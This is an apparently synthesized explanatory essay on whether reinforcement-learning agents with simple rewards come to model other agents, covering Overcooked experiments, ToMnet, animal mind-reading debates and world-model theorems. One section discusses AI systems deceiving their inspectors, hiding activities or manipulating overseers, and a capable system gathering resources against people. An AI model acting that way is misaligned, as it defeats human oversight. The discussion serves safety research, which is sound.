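# Do agents trained on sparse, simple rewards develop rich models of other agents?

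## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. The reward can be as simple as a point for a win or for a finished dish. Many of these agents work among people or other artificial agents whose skills, aims and knowledge they cannot observe. Researchers disagree about whether training on a simple reward leads an agent to form internal models of those others, and about how detailed such models become. The question matters in practice because the answer bears on how far an agent with a simple objective could learn to manipulate people.

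*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) provides a small and fairly clean example. It describes an agent trained in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, fill pots with ingredients and serve the soup. The agent earned reward for each soup the pair delivered. Every episode (one round of play) brought a different partner, and partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve. The agent was never given those speeds and could only watch what the partner did. An extra action let it set which of the two jobs the partner worked on. Assigning jobs well required knowing something about the partner, but nothing in the training rewarded the agent for knowing it.

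An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. At each step, the policy assigns a probability to every possible action based on what the agent observes, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The kitchen policy had to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ over all the partners the agent might meet. This is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later soups counting a little less because the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The partners' speeds are not part of the reward and matter only because the same division of labour yields more soup with some partners than with others.

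Partial observability means that the agent's observations leave out something that affects the outcome, here the partner's speeds. Memory helps because the agent cannot tell from a single observation whether a motionless cook is slow or is waiting for a pot. A recurrent network provides memory by carrying an internal state from step to step, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), where oₜ is the current observation, so the state can depend on everything the agent has seen so far. Anything the agent learns about a particular partner during an episode must be stored in that state.

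Many experiments use self-play, in which an agent trains against or alongside copies or earlier versions of itself. This makes partners easy to supply, but the copies can settle on conventions that only they use. In *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), cooks trained by self-play signaled a recipe by putting an ingredient on the middle counter. Cooks from a separate training run did not share this convention, and the mixed pairs stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish.

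### Sparse, simple and narrow

People often conflate three properties when they talk about agents trained on "winning" or "passing the tests". A sparse reward arrives rarely, typically once at the end of a task, whereas a dense reward arrives on most steps. A simple objective can be stated briefly, even if it is hard to achieve. A narrow task covers a small range of situations.

Sparsity concerns the timing of feedback. Sparse feedback makes learning harder but need not change the agent's final objective. In the kitchen example, Mon-Williams and colleagues added temporary, shrinking rewards for putting onions in the pot and for cooking a soup with the right ingredients during the first 5 million of 15 million training steps. So "rewarded only for soups" describes the last two thirds of training. The feedback became sparser, but the final objective remained just as simple. A sparse reward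 can also have a complicated objective, as when an examiner marks an essay once against thirty criteria.

How narrow a task is depends on the environment the agent trains in. A cook who always works with the same partner in the same kitchen has a narrow task, and a new partner in every episode broadens it without changing the reward rule. Similarly, "make money" is a very short objective, but it covers negotiating, advertising and hiring. The "reward is enough" hypothesis holds that maximising a simple reward in a rich environment could produce most of what people call intelligence, and much of the argument over it depends on how rich the environment is.

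### Five levels of richness

Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model as a function that takes part of the interaction history as input and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, type or goal. This definition is broad enough to include fictitious play, a 1951 method in which each player counts how often the other has made each move and treats those frequencies as the other's strategy. Researchers often call building such models opponent modelling, even when the agents are partners, because much of the early work dealt with chess and similar contests.

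Questions about manipulation require distinguishing a count of another agent's moves from an understanding of its false beliefs. A narrower definition is therefore more useful, in which a model of another agent is information inside one agent about another's traits, goals or beliefs that the first can use to predict or influence the second. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, knowledge and beliefs, including false beliefs, to others and to use them to make predictions. There is no agreed formal definition of theory of mind for machines. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, criticizes the field's reliance on partial and implicit definitions and proposes a formal one.

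Five levels are enough to sort most of the evidence. Gessler and colleagues' kitchen can illustrate all five because it contains hidden information. A panel shows which dish the cooks must deliver, but only a cook standing near the panel can read it, and the dish can change after a delivery. In some layouts, a cook can also press a button that reveals the recipe for a while, but pressing it deducts points. The five levels are not part of Gessler and colleagues' design.

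| Level | What the agent tracks | Example in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about this partner; a fixed reaction to typical behaviour | The cook steps aside at a narrow passage because cooks usually come through it |
| 1 | Traits, such as skill | The cook notices that this partner serves slowly and takes over the serving |
| 2 | Goals | The cook sees which ingredient the partner is carrying and infers the dish |
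| 3 | Knowledge and beliefs, including false ones | The panel changes while the partner is too far away to read it, and the cook expects the partner to go on making the old dish |
| 4 | Beliefs about beliefs | The cook has read the new recipe, realises that the partner thinks otherwise, and expects the partner to waste points on the button |

The example for level 2 resembles an existing test. *OvercookedV2* includes layouts in which only one cook can read the recipe. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses one of these layouts to test whether the other cook can infer the dish from what its partner carries and puts in the pot. A cook that merely copied its partner's last ingredient might do quite well on this test without representing any goal.

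Higher-order reasoning about other agents does not always help. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) cites simulations by de Weerd and colleagues in which agents that reasoned about what others thought they were thinking did better in unpredictable negotiations but worse in simpler ones, where the drawbacks of this reasoning outweighed its benefits.

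### Models by design and models from reward

An agent may have a model of other agents because its designers built one in. The standard example is ToMnet, a neural network that Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). ToMnet takes no actions in the world it watches and earns no reward there. It learns by correcting its predictions about what other agents do. A "character net" condenses recordings of an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers, and a "mental state net" does the same for the current episode so far. From these two summaries and the present scene, a "prediction net" estimates the agent's next move, the object it will eventually take and the squares it will visit.

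The observed agents moved around small grids with walls and coloured objects, and each had a favourite object. ToMnet learned to infer the favourite from a few observations of an agent's past behaviour, which is level 2. To reach level 3, Rabinowitz and colleagues adapted the Sally-Anne test for children. In the original, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. In the grid version, an agent saw its favourite object, then had to walk to a waypoint before coming back for it. When it reached the waypoint, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only a 5-by-5 window around itself, so a swap changed its route only if it happened close by.

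ToMnet's input showed the whole grid, including every swap, yet it predicted that an agent that had missed the swap would return to the old location. Its estimates of how far the agents could see were imprecise, but the pattern held even when the training data contained no swaps. To get explicit reports of belief, Rabinowitz and colleagues also had to train ToMnet on the agents' own readouts of where they believed the objects were. They doubt that this would scale, since other minds in the real world do not come with such labels.

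ToMnet's training penalized every mistake it made about another agent. The kitchen agent loses reward for a wrong idea of its partner only when the mistake reduces the soup delivered, and no part of its network is set aside for modeling partners. If it forms a model of its partner, that model is emergent, meaning a by-product of task reward. Hybrid agents earn task reward but also have a dedicated module for representing others, trained with a separate signal. ToMnet and the hybrids show that ordinary networks can learn models of other agents when trained directly to do so. They don't show whether rewarding an agent only for winning, or for delivering soup, is enough.

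### Reading behaviour or reading minds

We can't tell from an agent's success which level produced it. The original Overcooked was for years a popular test of whether agents can work with strangers, and Gessler and colleagues studied why agents fail it. In one layout, ten agents that had trained separately in self-play averaged 163 points with their own copies and 59 with one another. When the researchers repeated the training but started the episodes from a wide variety of mid-game positions, the average with strangers rose to 140. The new agents had still trained only with themselves, but they had seen more arrangements of cooks, pots and plates. An agent at level 0 can therefore score well with strangers in that kitchen.

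Even simpler systems can behave in ways that look social. Gurney points to simulations in which finite state machines, programs that move through a fixed set of states by simple rules, came to coordinate, cooperate and fight as they evolved together.

Animal psychologists have argued over this problem for decades. Borg (2018), in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, describes the central case. A subordinate chimpanzee watches food being hidden, and later goes for it more readily if a dominant rival did not see the hiding. The subordinate may be reasoning about what the rival saw, or it may be responding to whether an unbroken line ran from the rival's open eyes to the food. The psychologists Penn and Povinelli argue for the second reading and ask what "unique causal work" an idea of seeing would do that facts about eyes and lines would not. In Borg's reconstruction of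 the argument, anyone who infers a mental state has only behaviour and surroundings to infer it from, so another explanation is always available that goes straight from behaviour and surroundings to the prediction. The argument then appeals to parsimony to favour this simpler explanation and concludes that the animal is a behaviour reader.

*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes the same dispute over infants, who might pass non-verbal false-belief tests by using the rule that people go to where they last saw something. The same rule would account for much of ToMnet's success in its grid-world test. Borg disputes this explanation for human adults, arguing that reading people's behaviour lets us predict what they will do only if we already attribute mental states to them.

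The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed one experimental answer, the goggles test. An animal first tries on two pairs of goggles that differ outwardly only in colour, one transparent and one opaque, and then sees somebody else wearing a pair. The wearer's behaviour doesn't show whether they can see, so the animal has to draw on its own experience. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18-month-old infants passed a version with blindfolds and that great apes passed some versions. In the paper's own experiment, 92 pet dogs encountered see-through and opaque screens inside tunnels, and they did not pass.

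A recent debate about bonobos concerns the case closest to that of a reward-trained agent. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested three bonobos that could get a treat if a human partner found it under one of several cups. They pointed more often, and faster, when a screen had kept the partner from seeing where the food went. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, replies that the bonobos could have learned this behavior from reward. In the warm-up trials, they had seen that a partner who watched the food being hidden would find it without any pointing. When the partner had not seen the hiding, a bonobo that did not point got the food only a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye had looked for signs of learning and found none.

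Royka and Santos (2025) raise a different doubt in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*. A bonobo with no idea what its partner knows would still benefit from pointing, because pointing makes the partner more likely to choose the right cup. Royka and Santos would be persuaded that bonobos attribute ignorance if they showed specific expectations about ignorant partners, such as surprise when one picks the right hiding place out of fifty on the first try.

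Tauzin's objection applies more strongly to artificial agents than to apes. A bonobo in this study had a few hundred trials at most, whereas the kitchen agent had 15 million steps in which to learn whatever regularities led to reward. Its success in familiar situations is therefore weak evidence of its level, and tests with partners it never met in training provide better evidence.

*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* presents Whiten's "intervening variable" proposal as the closest thing to common ground in the animal dispute. Under this proposal, a mind reader combines many different cues into one internal state, such as "she has seen it", and that state guides many different responses. Researchers can search a neural network for such a state and alter it to see whether behaviour changes with it, which is much harder to do with apes.

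### Ability, incentive and opportunity to manipulate

An agent manipulates another when it influences the other's beliefs or choices for its own ends, in ways that bypass or exploit the other's reasoning. Giving a true and relevant reason is not manipulation, and neither is giving an open instruction, as the kitchen agent can do by setting its partner's job.

An agent can manipulate others without reaching the upper levels of the scale. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* gives the example of a raven that appears to hide food in front of onlookers while keeping it in its beak. The raven may have no notion of what the onlookers falsely believe; it only needs to have learned that they then search in the wrong place. Evidence that an agent lacks a theory of mind therefore doesn't show that it can't deceive. A richer model should still let an agent deceive in more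 ways, since an agent that can work out what a stranger believes does not have to discover each deception by trial and error.

To manipulate others, an agent needs an incentive and an opportunity as well as the ability. It has an incentive if misleading them would better serve its objective, and an opportunity if it can affect what they see, hear or choose. The cooks in the soup kitchen have no incentive to mislead each other, because they share one count of soups and confusing a partner lowers it. Rewarding each cook only for its own soups would create an incentive, though that objective takes no more words to state. Opportunity can vary independently. For example, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained one comparison group of agents that had no control over the partner's job.

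The three affect one another in training. Reward can only strengthen behaviour that the agent has tried, so an agent that never has a chance to mislead anyone will not learn from reward how to do it, however much it would gain. But a language model may already have learned a great deal about how people deceive one another from predicting human text, before reinforcement learning begins.

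## Two opposed arguments from simple objectives

Some people argue that because an agent's objective is simple, it will never learn enough about people to manipulate them. Others think that pursuing a simple objective in a rich enough world produces social skill along with every other part of intelligence. Splitting each argument into its premises first makes later evidence easier to weigh.

### The argument that simplicity protects

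1. A simple objective gives an agent little reason to model people.
2. Without a reason to model people, the agent forms no model of them.
3. Without a model of people, the agent cannot manipulate them.

If all three premises hold, an agent that only tries to win games or pass tests poses no risk of manipulation, however good it becomes at its task.

Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) comes closest to defending this position. They asked AI safety researchers to put more effort into designing very capable systems that don't use "human models", meaning models of what people prefer, or of how they think and behave, learned from what people say, do and approve of.

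Their argument does not involve short reward functions. They want to keep information about humans out of a system, and a short objective can still introduce a lot of it. For example, "maximise the number of users who approve" is about as short as "prove the theorem". When they discuss objectives, they focus on subject matter. If a bug turned a limited task into the unlimited pursuit of some goal, they would rather the goal were something abstract, such as puzzle solving, than something close to human preferences. An accidental sign flip would do far more harm in the second case.

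Their main example is an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Before using it, people test it on made-up cities and inspect the designs, which come with supporting arguments and figures. If the system knows about transit but not about people, it can pass the inspection mainly by producing good designs. If it also knows what people find convincing, it can pass with designs that only look good, and the inspectors should expect it to fool them to the extent that such designs are easier to produce than good ones.

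Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate designs are good and the inspectors approve every good one. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, an approved design is good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If the system uses its knowledge of the inspectors to get 80% of the bad ones approved, that probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that keeping human models out does not entirely remove the problem. When inspectors reject a flawed design, the developers adjust the system and try again. After enough rounds, they may produce a version whose flaws the inspectors miss, even though nothing in it represents an inspector. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure in a system that can aim directly at human approval.

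They apply the same reasoning to manipulation, writing that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". They think a good psychological model of humans makes it much easier for a system to find loopholes in its security, hide its activities or manipulate its overseers. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that such a model is indispensable. Two possible counterexamples to it are the raven that seems to fool onlookers by pretending to hide food and the transit system that gets past inspectors after many rounds of debugging.

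Premise 2 depends on what besides its task could give an agent a model of people. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in a program-generated virtual environment to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video that people made. A language model trained to pass software tests can already have a model of people from reading their writing, even though the tests gave it no reason to build one. Even without such data, an agent can learn something about people from its task. Abstract puzzles reveal a little about the people who devised them, and designing a transit network requires knowing something about passengers.

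A related proposal, often called STEM AI, turns the advice into a training plan. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activity, to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. The hope is that the system could advance fields such as protein folding without knowing enough about people to trick them. But it might design other AI systems that do reason about people, and it could not help with work that involves humans, including much of the work of making AI safe.

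Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof shows what such training can look like. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that it started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. It became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof checker's feedback contains no human opinions, so anything AlphaProof learned about people must have come from the human proofs and problems.

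### Oversight and late learning

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, has argued with Garrabrant about how far to pursue this approach. Shah agrees that developers should steer AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. He thinks how much a system learns about people depends largely on its task and less on the source of its feedback.

Garrabrant answers that people who give feedback on a system's reasoning apply their own standards, even in physics, where a result is right or wrong no matter who checks it. A system that has to satisfy these people will learn a good deal about them. Shah came to accept this point but doubted that it adds much in a field like marketing, where the task already teaches the system about people. The two still disagree about what to do. Shah thinks human oversight of a system's reasoning could make it much safer, and a developer who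 insists on keeping models of humans out of the system has to give up much of that oversight.

Garrabrant has less faith in oversight. Inspectors might learn to tell from a network's internal activity whether it is processing physics or people, but distinguishing honest from manipulative reasoning about the same people looks much harder. If the system is supposed to contain no reasoning about humans, inspectors have a clearer rule to enforce. On this version of the argument, developers have to check that human models are absent and cannot infer their absence from the objective.

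A capable enough reasoner might also build its model of people later, when it needs one. Shah finds science-only training fairly reassuring for systems somewhat smarter than humans and much more worrying for systems far beyond that. If such a system has goals, more resources would probably help it achieve them. Getting resources means learning about the outside world, including its people. The system could learn about them quickly and then act against them. Garrabrant doesn't propose relying on such systems forever.

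On this objection, a system may have no model of people when training ends but could later acquire a reason to form one. Much depends on what the system can observe. A theorem prover that reads only formal statements has little material for learning about people, while a research assistant with a web browser has a great deal.

### Short objectives can need complicated policies

Board games show that a simple aim can require complex knowledge. Premise 1 draws some of its appeal from the opposite assumption. In Go, AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by self-play, received a reward only at the last move, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) lists some of what it had to learn in order to win, such as new openings, the balance between influence and territory, and when to play safe. With the same method, it learned different things in chess,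 including how to keep its pieces mobile and its king safe.

The best policy depends on both the reward and the environment, including its rules and any other agents in it. The objective "win the game" is equally short for noughts and crosses, chess and poker, but a player needs to know very different things to win each one.

A short program could play perfect chess by trying every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of every possible game, then choosing the move with the best guaranteed result. No computer could finish that calculation. A player with limited time has to rely on knowledge of which positions are promising, and a trained network stores a great deal of it. An objective can therefore be short, and there can even be a short program that pursues it perfectly, while any agent that could exist has to learn a lot to pursue it well.

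Chess does not show that short objectives lead to models of other minds. The exhaustive program picks moves that hold up against every opponent, so facts about a particular opponent are useless to it. Such facts help a player who wants to set traps that this opponent is likely to fall into.

Conversely, a long objective may not require any knowledge of people. For example, the reward for a chemical plant's controller might have forty terms for temperatures, pressures and costs. Premise 1 is more plausible as a claim about narrow tasks that don't involve people than as a claim about short objectives.

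### The argument that simplicity sets no limit

1. In an environment with other agents, an agent that can anticipate and influence them earns more reward, even if the reward is simple.
2. A good enough learner acquires the abilities that its environment repeatedly rewards.
3. Anticipating and influencing others well requires a model of them.

On this view, a simple objective does not limit how well an agent can model or manipulate people. Silver and colleagues defend the first two premises, but their conclusion is about behaviour. Reaching a conclusion about internal models also requires the third premise. Theorems about when a successful agent must contain a model are relevant to that premise.

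The two arguments could rest on the same account of learning. If an agent forms a model of others exactly when doing so increases its reward, premise 2 is true in both lists. The arguments differ on whether a simple objective is a sign that modelling people will not increase reward.

Silver and colleagues define social intelligence as the ability to understand other agents and interact effectively with them. They argue that "if an environment needs social intelligence", for instance because it contains animals or humans, "reward maximisation will produce social intelligence". They reason that, for a single learner, other agents are part of the environment, and the learner observes and affects them as it does everything else. An opponent that changes its behaviour after a few rounds is like a jammed door that opens only on the nth attempt. In both cases the learner does better if it can predict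 what happens next.

Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To stay fed, it has to find nuts, remember where it stored them and bluff about their location so that others do not steal them. Another of their examples is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, which would benefit from encouraging young children to make less mess. Both agents gain from influencing others, although neither reward is defined in terms of other agents. Both examples are invented, so they illustrate the argument but are not evidence that training produces such skills.

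Game theorists often describe good social behaviour as an equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Silver and colleagues think that maximising reward can do better, because it lets an agent exploit its opponents' mistakes. The agent then benefits from knowing about particular opponents. But if it cannot identify in advance which strategies others will follow, it has to hedge with behaviour that is effective against all of them. Such an agent might not need a model of the individual it is facing.

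Premise 2 is close to true by definition for a perfect maximiser, because if the highest reward takes social skill, then any agent that earns it has social skill. But real training stops well short of the maximum. Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They still conjecture that powerful agents in complex environments will succeed in practice.

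The conjecture is hard to refute because, when an agent develops no social skill, a defender can reply that the environment did not require it or that the learner was too weak. Tests are more informative in environments where researchers know beforehand how much modelling other agents would raise the reward.

Specialists in multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives several separate rewards, object to the hypothesis because it relies on a single number. They accept that maximising one number can produce knowledge, imitation and some use of language, but doubt that it accounts for more sophisticated social behaviour, such as persuading someone today while keeping their future trust. An agent that learns about each reward separately can also rebalance them when circumstances change, whereas a single combined reward fixes the balance in advance.

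The point about rebalancing has some force for agents whose goals change. The persuasion example is weaker, because a long-run sum of rewards can already include that trade-off. If losing a customer's trust means fewer sales next year, deceiving the customer today lowers the total, unless the agent discounts the future too heavily. The agent therefore has a reason to be honest, or to deceive in ways the customer won't discover. The same critics think an agent that maximizes a single number would be more dangerous if it became generally intelligent, so on that point they are closer to people worried by the second argument than to people who trust the first.

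### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

Silver and Sutton restated the hypothesis more cautiously in 2025, writing that a single reward signal, optimised very effectively, "may be sufficient to induce broadly capable intelligence". Their reason is still that reaching a simple goal in a complex environment often takes many skills. They acknowledge that pursuing one fixed signal does not seem like a way to build a general assistant that users can steer.

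Their solution is a reward that adapts to the user. If the user asks for help getting fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into one score, and later adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user is. The agent still maximises a single number, but the rule for computing it is no longer short and depends partly on the user's reactions.

They also suggest that a health assistant could plan with a world model, a learned predictor of the consequences of its actions. The predictor might estimate how a recommendation would change the user's heart rate and what the user would say next. This would be a model of a person, but not clearly an emergent one, because the designers would have built in a component for it, as in ToMnet.

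Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company was valued at $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. One of its investors, Sovereign AI (2026), says the goal is to build systems that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data.

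Training in simulated worlds with little human data is also close to what Kumar and Garrabrant recommended for keeping human models out of AI. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver expects simulations to help with safety for a different reason, which is that developers will be able to see how an agent behaves towards others, including less intelligent ones. These simulations have to contain other agents, and an agent trained among them may benefit from learning to predict and influence them. It could learn a great deal about handling other agents while knowing almost nothing about humans. Garrabrant considers reasoning about agents in general dangerous, though less so than reasoning about humans.

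## What theory says about when an agent must model others

The argument that a simple objective doesn't limit how richly an agent models others depends on the claim that an agent can't anticipate and influence others well without a model of them. Several recent theorems prove something similar about environments in general, which include other agents, but no theorem proves it about minds in particular. Simple calculations and evolutionary simulations can help answer the separate question of whether a model of others earns enough reward to be worth learning.

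### Reading a model off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a particular next state with a fixed probability P. Here, a world model is a set of estimates P̂ of these probabilities. The agent sees the state in full, can get from any state to any other, and never chooses at random.

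The agent receives goals as instructions. A goal is a sequence of n sub-goals to achieve in order, where n is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare the chance that the repair fails with the chance that it finds no engineer. An agent is competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. With δ = 0 the agent is optimal, and with δ = 0.2 it reaches at least 80% of the best possible success rate.

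The proof uses either-or choices of this kind to measure probabilities. Suppose a sticky door opens with some unknown probability when the agent pushes it. The agent must commit in advance to one of two goals: the door opens at most k times in 50 pushes, or it opens more than k times. A competent agent commits to the more likely goal. When k is small it chooses "more than k", and when k is large it chooses "at most k". If it switches at about k = 35, the experimenter can infer from the agent's choices alone that the door opens roughly 70% of the time.

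Richens and colleagues prove that estimates obtained in this way satisfy

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability of a transition, P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, n is the greatest goal depth at which the agent is competent, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For an optimal agent and a transition with P = 0.5, the bound on the error in P̂ is √(0.5/(n − 1)). This equals 0.1 at n = 51 and 0.05 at n = 201, so halving the bound requires goals about four times as deep. An agent with δ = 0.5 can do only half as well as the best possible agent, but the bound still falls to 0.1 at n = 101.

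The bound is much less informative about rare events. With P = 0.01, δ = 0 and n = 51, it comes to about 0.02, twice the probability. An agent could meet the standard without distinguishing an event that happens once in a hundred tries from one that never happens.

The guarantee assumes that the agent is competent at every goal in the set, although the proof uses only n of them. Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that each failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

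A companion theorem covers short-sighted agents, which care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices can't be used to bound any transition probability. An agent picking the better of two doors needs to know only which is more likely to open, so its choice doesn't show whether both open nearly always or hardly ever. Short-sighted agents may still have a model, but their success isn't evidence that they do. A program that always sends the message most likely to get a click needs only a ranking of messages.

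The main theorem shows that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's probabilities, but it doesn't show how the agent uses that information. The agent might plan with it, or might have stored it as a large collection of habits.

### Uneven competence and hidden facts

Real agents are good at some things and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any δ below 1, a suboptimal deterministic agent that acts only on the current state and goal will fall short of the standard at some goal, perhaps a very deep one. They therefore certify one transition at a time, using only goals whose success depends on that transition. For an optimal agent at n = 51, their error bound is 1/104, or about 0.01, compared with 0.1 from the earlier theorem.

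An agent can therefore know parts of its world well and be wrong about the rest. Lu and colleagues point out that success at a web task often depends on one step, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) likewise derives a partial world model from competence over a limited distribution of tasks. If the same holds for knowledge of people, a sales agent might accurately predict which offers customers accept but not what they do with the product afterwards.

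Another agent's skills, goals and beliefs are hidden, which makes them harder for the theory to handle. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that choose at random and cannot see the full state, provided δ is below one half. But the goals in the proof still refer to the true state. For example, an agent might be told to reach a room that it cannot recognise, and could succeed without ever finding out. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A reward for delivered soups is such a goal, because it is defined by visible soups and not by what the other cook believes.

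*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) states the goals in terms of observations and still shows that the agent needs some knowledge. Each test consists of a series of actions and a possible result, for example that the partner will serve a soup if the agent waits ten steps. The agent bets for or against the result. Its regret is the fraction of the best achievable success rate that it loses by betting badly. Nayebi assumes only that regret is low on average, so the agent may fail some tests completely or randomize its bets.

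If a result has an 80% chance of occurring, betting on it succeeds 80% of the time and betting against it 20%, so a bet on the wrong side gives up three quarters of the achievable success. If the likelier result in every test has at least an 80% chance, an agent with an average regret of 3% can place at most 4% of its bets on the wrong side, so it must have some internal means of predicting the results.

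An agent may need memory when two histories end in the same view but make different outcomes likely. Suppose an agent sees its partner standing beside a pot and must bet on whether a soup will be delivered within ten steps. The chance is 80% if the partner has been quick so far and 20% if it has been slow. An agent whose memory does not separate the two histories must bet the same way in both, so it will be right 50% of the time on average when it could have been right 80% of the time. Its regret, measured relative to the best achievable accuracy, is 37.5%. Any agent with lower regret on such pairs must remember something that distinguishes quick partners from slow ones.

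Nayebi applies this to tasks that come from several hidden "regimes". If a different regime would reverse a confident bet, a successful agent has to keep track of the regime. Nayebi compares the resulting internal variables to emotions, but the mathematics applies equally well to a partner's type. Of the theorems here, this one comes closest to showing that an agent must model its partner.

No result of this sort can show that an agent must draw distinctions that its goals never test. If quick and slow partners call for the same bets, an agent can ignore the difference without betting any worse. Even perfect betting may reveal little more than which side of 50% a probability lies on. For example, an agent should bet on a partner delivering on time whether the partner does so 60% or 90% of the time. Nayebi shows that recovering the actual probability takes further bets, in which the agent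 chooses between betting on the result and entering a lottery with known odds.

### Other agents as part of the environment

To apply these theorems to a partner, we can fold the partner's behaviour into the environment's probabilities. If the partner picks action b in state s with probability ρ(b | s), then

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ρ(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

where a is the agent's own action, s′ the next state and T the physical rules. Suppose the agent steps towards a narrow passage and will get through unless the partner steps in too. The probability of getting through is then the probability that the partner waits. An agent that has pinned down the first to within 0.1 has also pinned down the second to within 0.1. Because P depends on the agent's own action, accurate estimates include how the partner responds to what the agent does, which is useful for influencing the partner.

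Such estimates describe behaviour and need not contain anything resembling a belief. In the kitchen example, the recipe panel changes while the partner is too far away to read it. If the agent's reward depends on predicting which dish the partner will make next, its memory must distinguish partners who saw the change from those who did not. It could do this by representing what the partner believes, or by storing how far away the partner was standing. Either representation satisfies Nayebi's theorem, so the theorem cannot settle the dispute between mind reading and behaviour reading.

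The original theorem also assumes an agent that can follow many different instructions. An agent trained to play a game has one fixed goal. For example, an agent rewarded for cooking soup is never told to make its partner wait or to bet on where its partner will go. A policy for a single goal can consist of reactions that happen to work, without any general knowledge that could be recovered by giving the agent new goals. But a long and varied game may present so many different situations that it amounts to a broad set of tasks.

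The theorems fit even less well when partners are learning. They assume fixed probabilities, but a learning partner's behavior changes over time. This is normal in self-play, where the opponent changes every time the agent improves. In principle, we could restore fixed probabilities by treating the partner's memory and learning as part of the state. But that adds a lot of hidden state, and it can break the assumption that the agent can return to any earlier state, because a partner who has been cheated once may never be as trusting again.

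### When a model of the other agent pays

Even where no theorem applies, we can ask how much extra reward an agent would gain by modeling others. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability earns 0 on average against anyone. This is the equilibrium strategy, and it requires no information about the opponent.

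Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 a round on average. Paper is the best response to this opponent, while the equilibrium strategy still earns 0. But always playing paper is risky, because an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

An agent trained only against this rock-lover would learn to play paper every time, a fixed reaction at the bottom of the five-level scale, and would not need a model of anyone. A model becomes useful when opponents vary. Suppose a third of them favour rock, a third paper and a third scissors, each with the same 50-25-25 pattern. Taken together, they play every move equally often, so any fixed strategy earns an average of 0. A player who works out which opponent it is facing can earn 0.25 a round. Seeing a single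 move raises the expected earnings in the next round from 0 to about 0.06. The player can do all this by counting moves, without any idea of what the opponent believes.

de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, describe how this worked out in a programming contest for the game. Random play earned only an average score, because some entrants were predictable and stronger programs profited from them. The winner in 2000 looked for patterns in its opponents' moves and allowed for the possibility that they were doing the same to it. An agent that only has to avoid losing can do without this knowledge, and some of the strongest poker programs aim for a guarantee of the same kind.

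The guarantee holds for two players whose interests are directly opposed. Cooperative tasks often have several equilibria, and an agent that follows one convention does badly with a partner that follows another.

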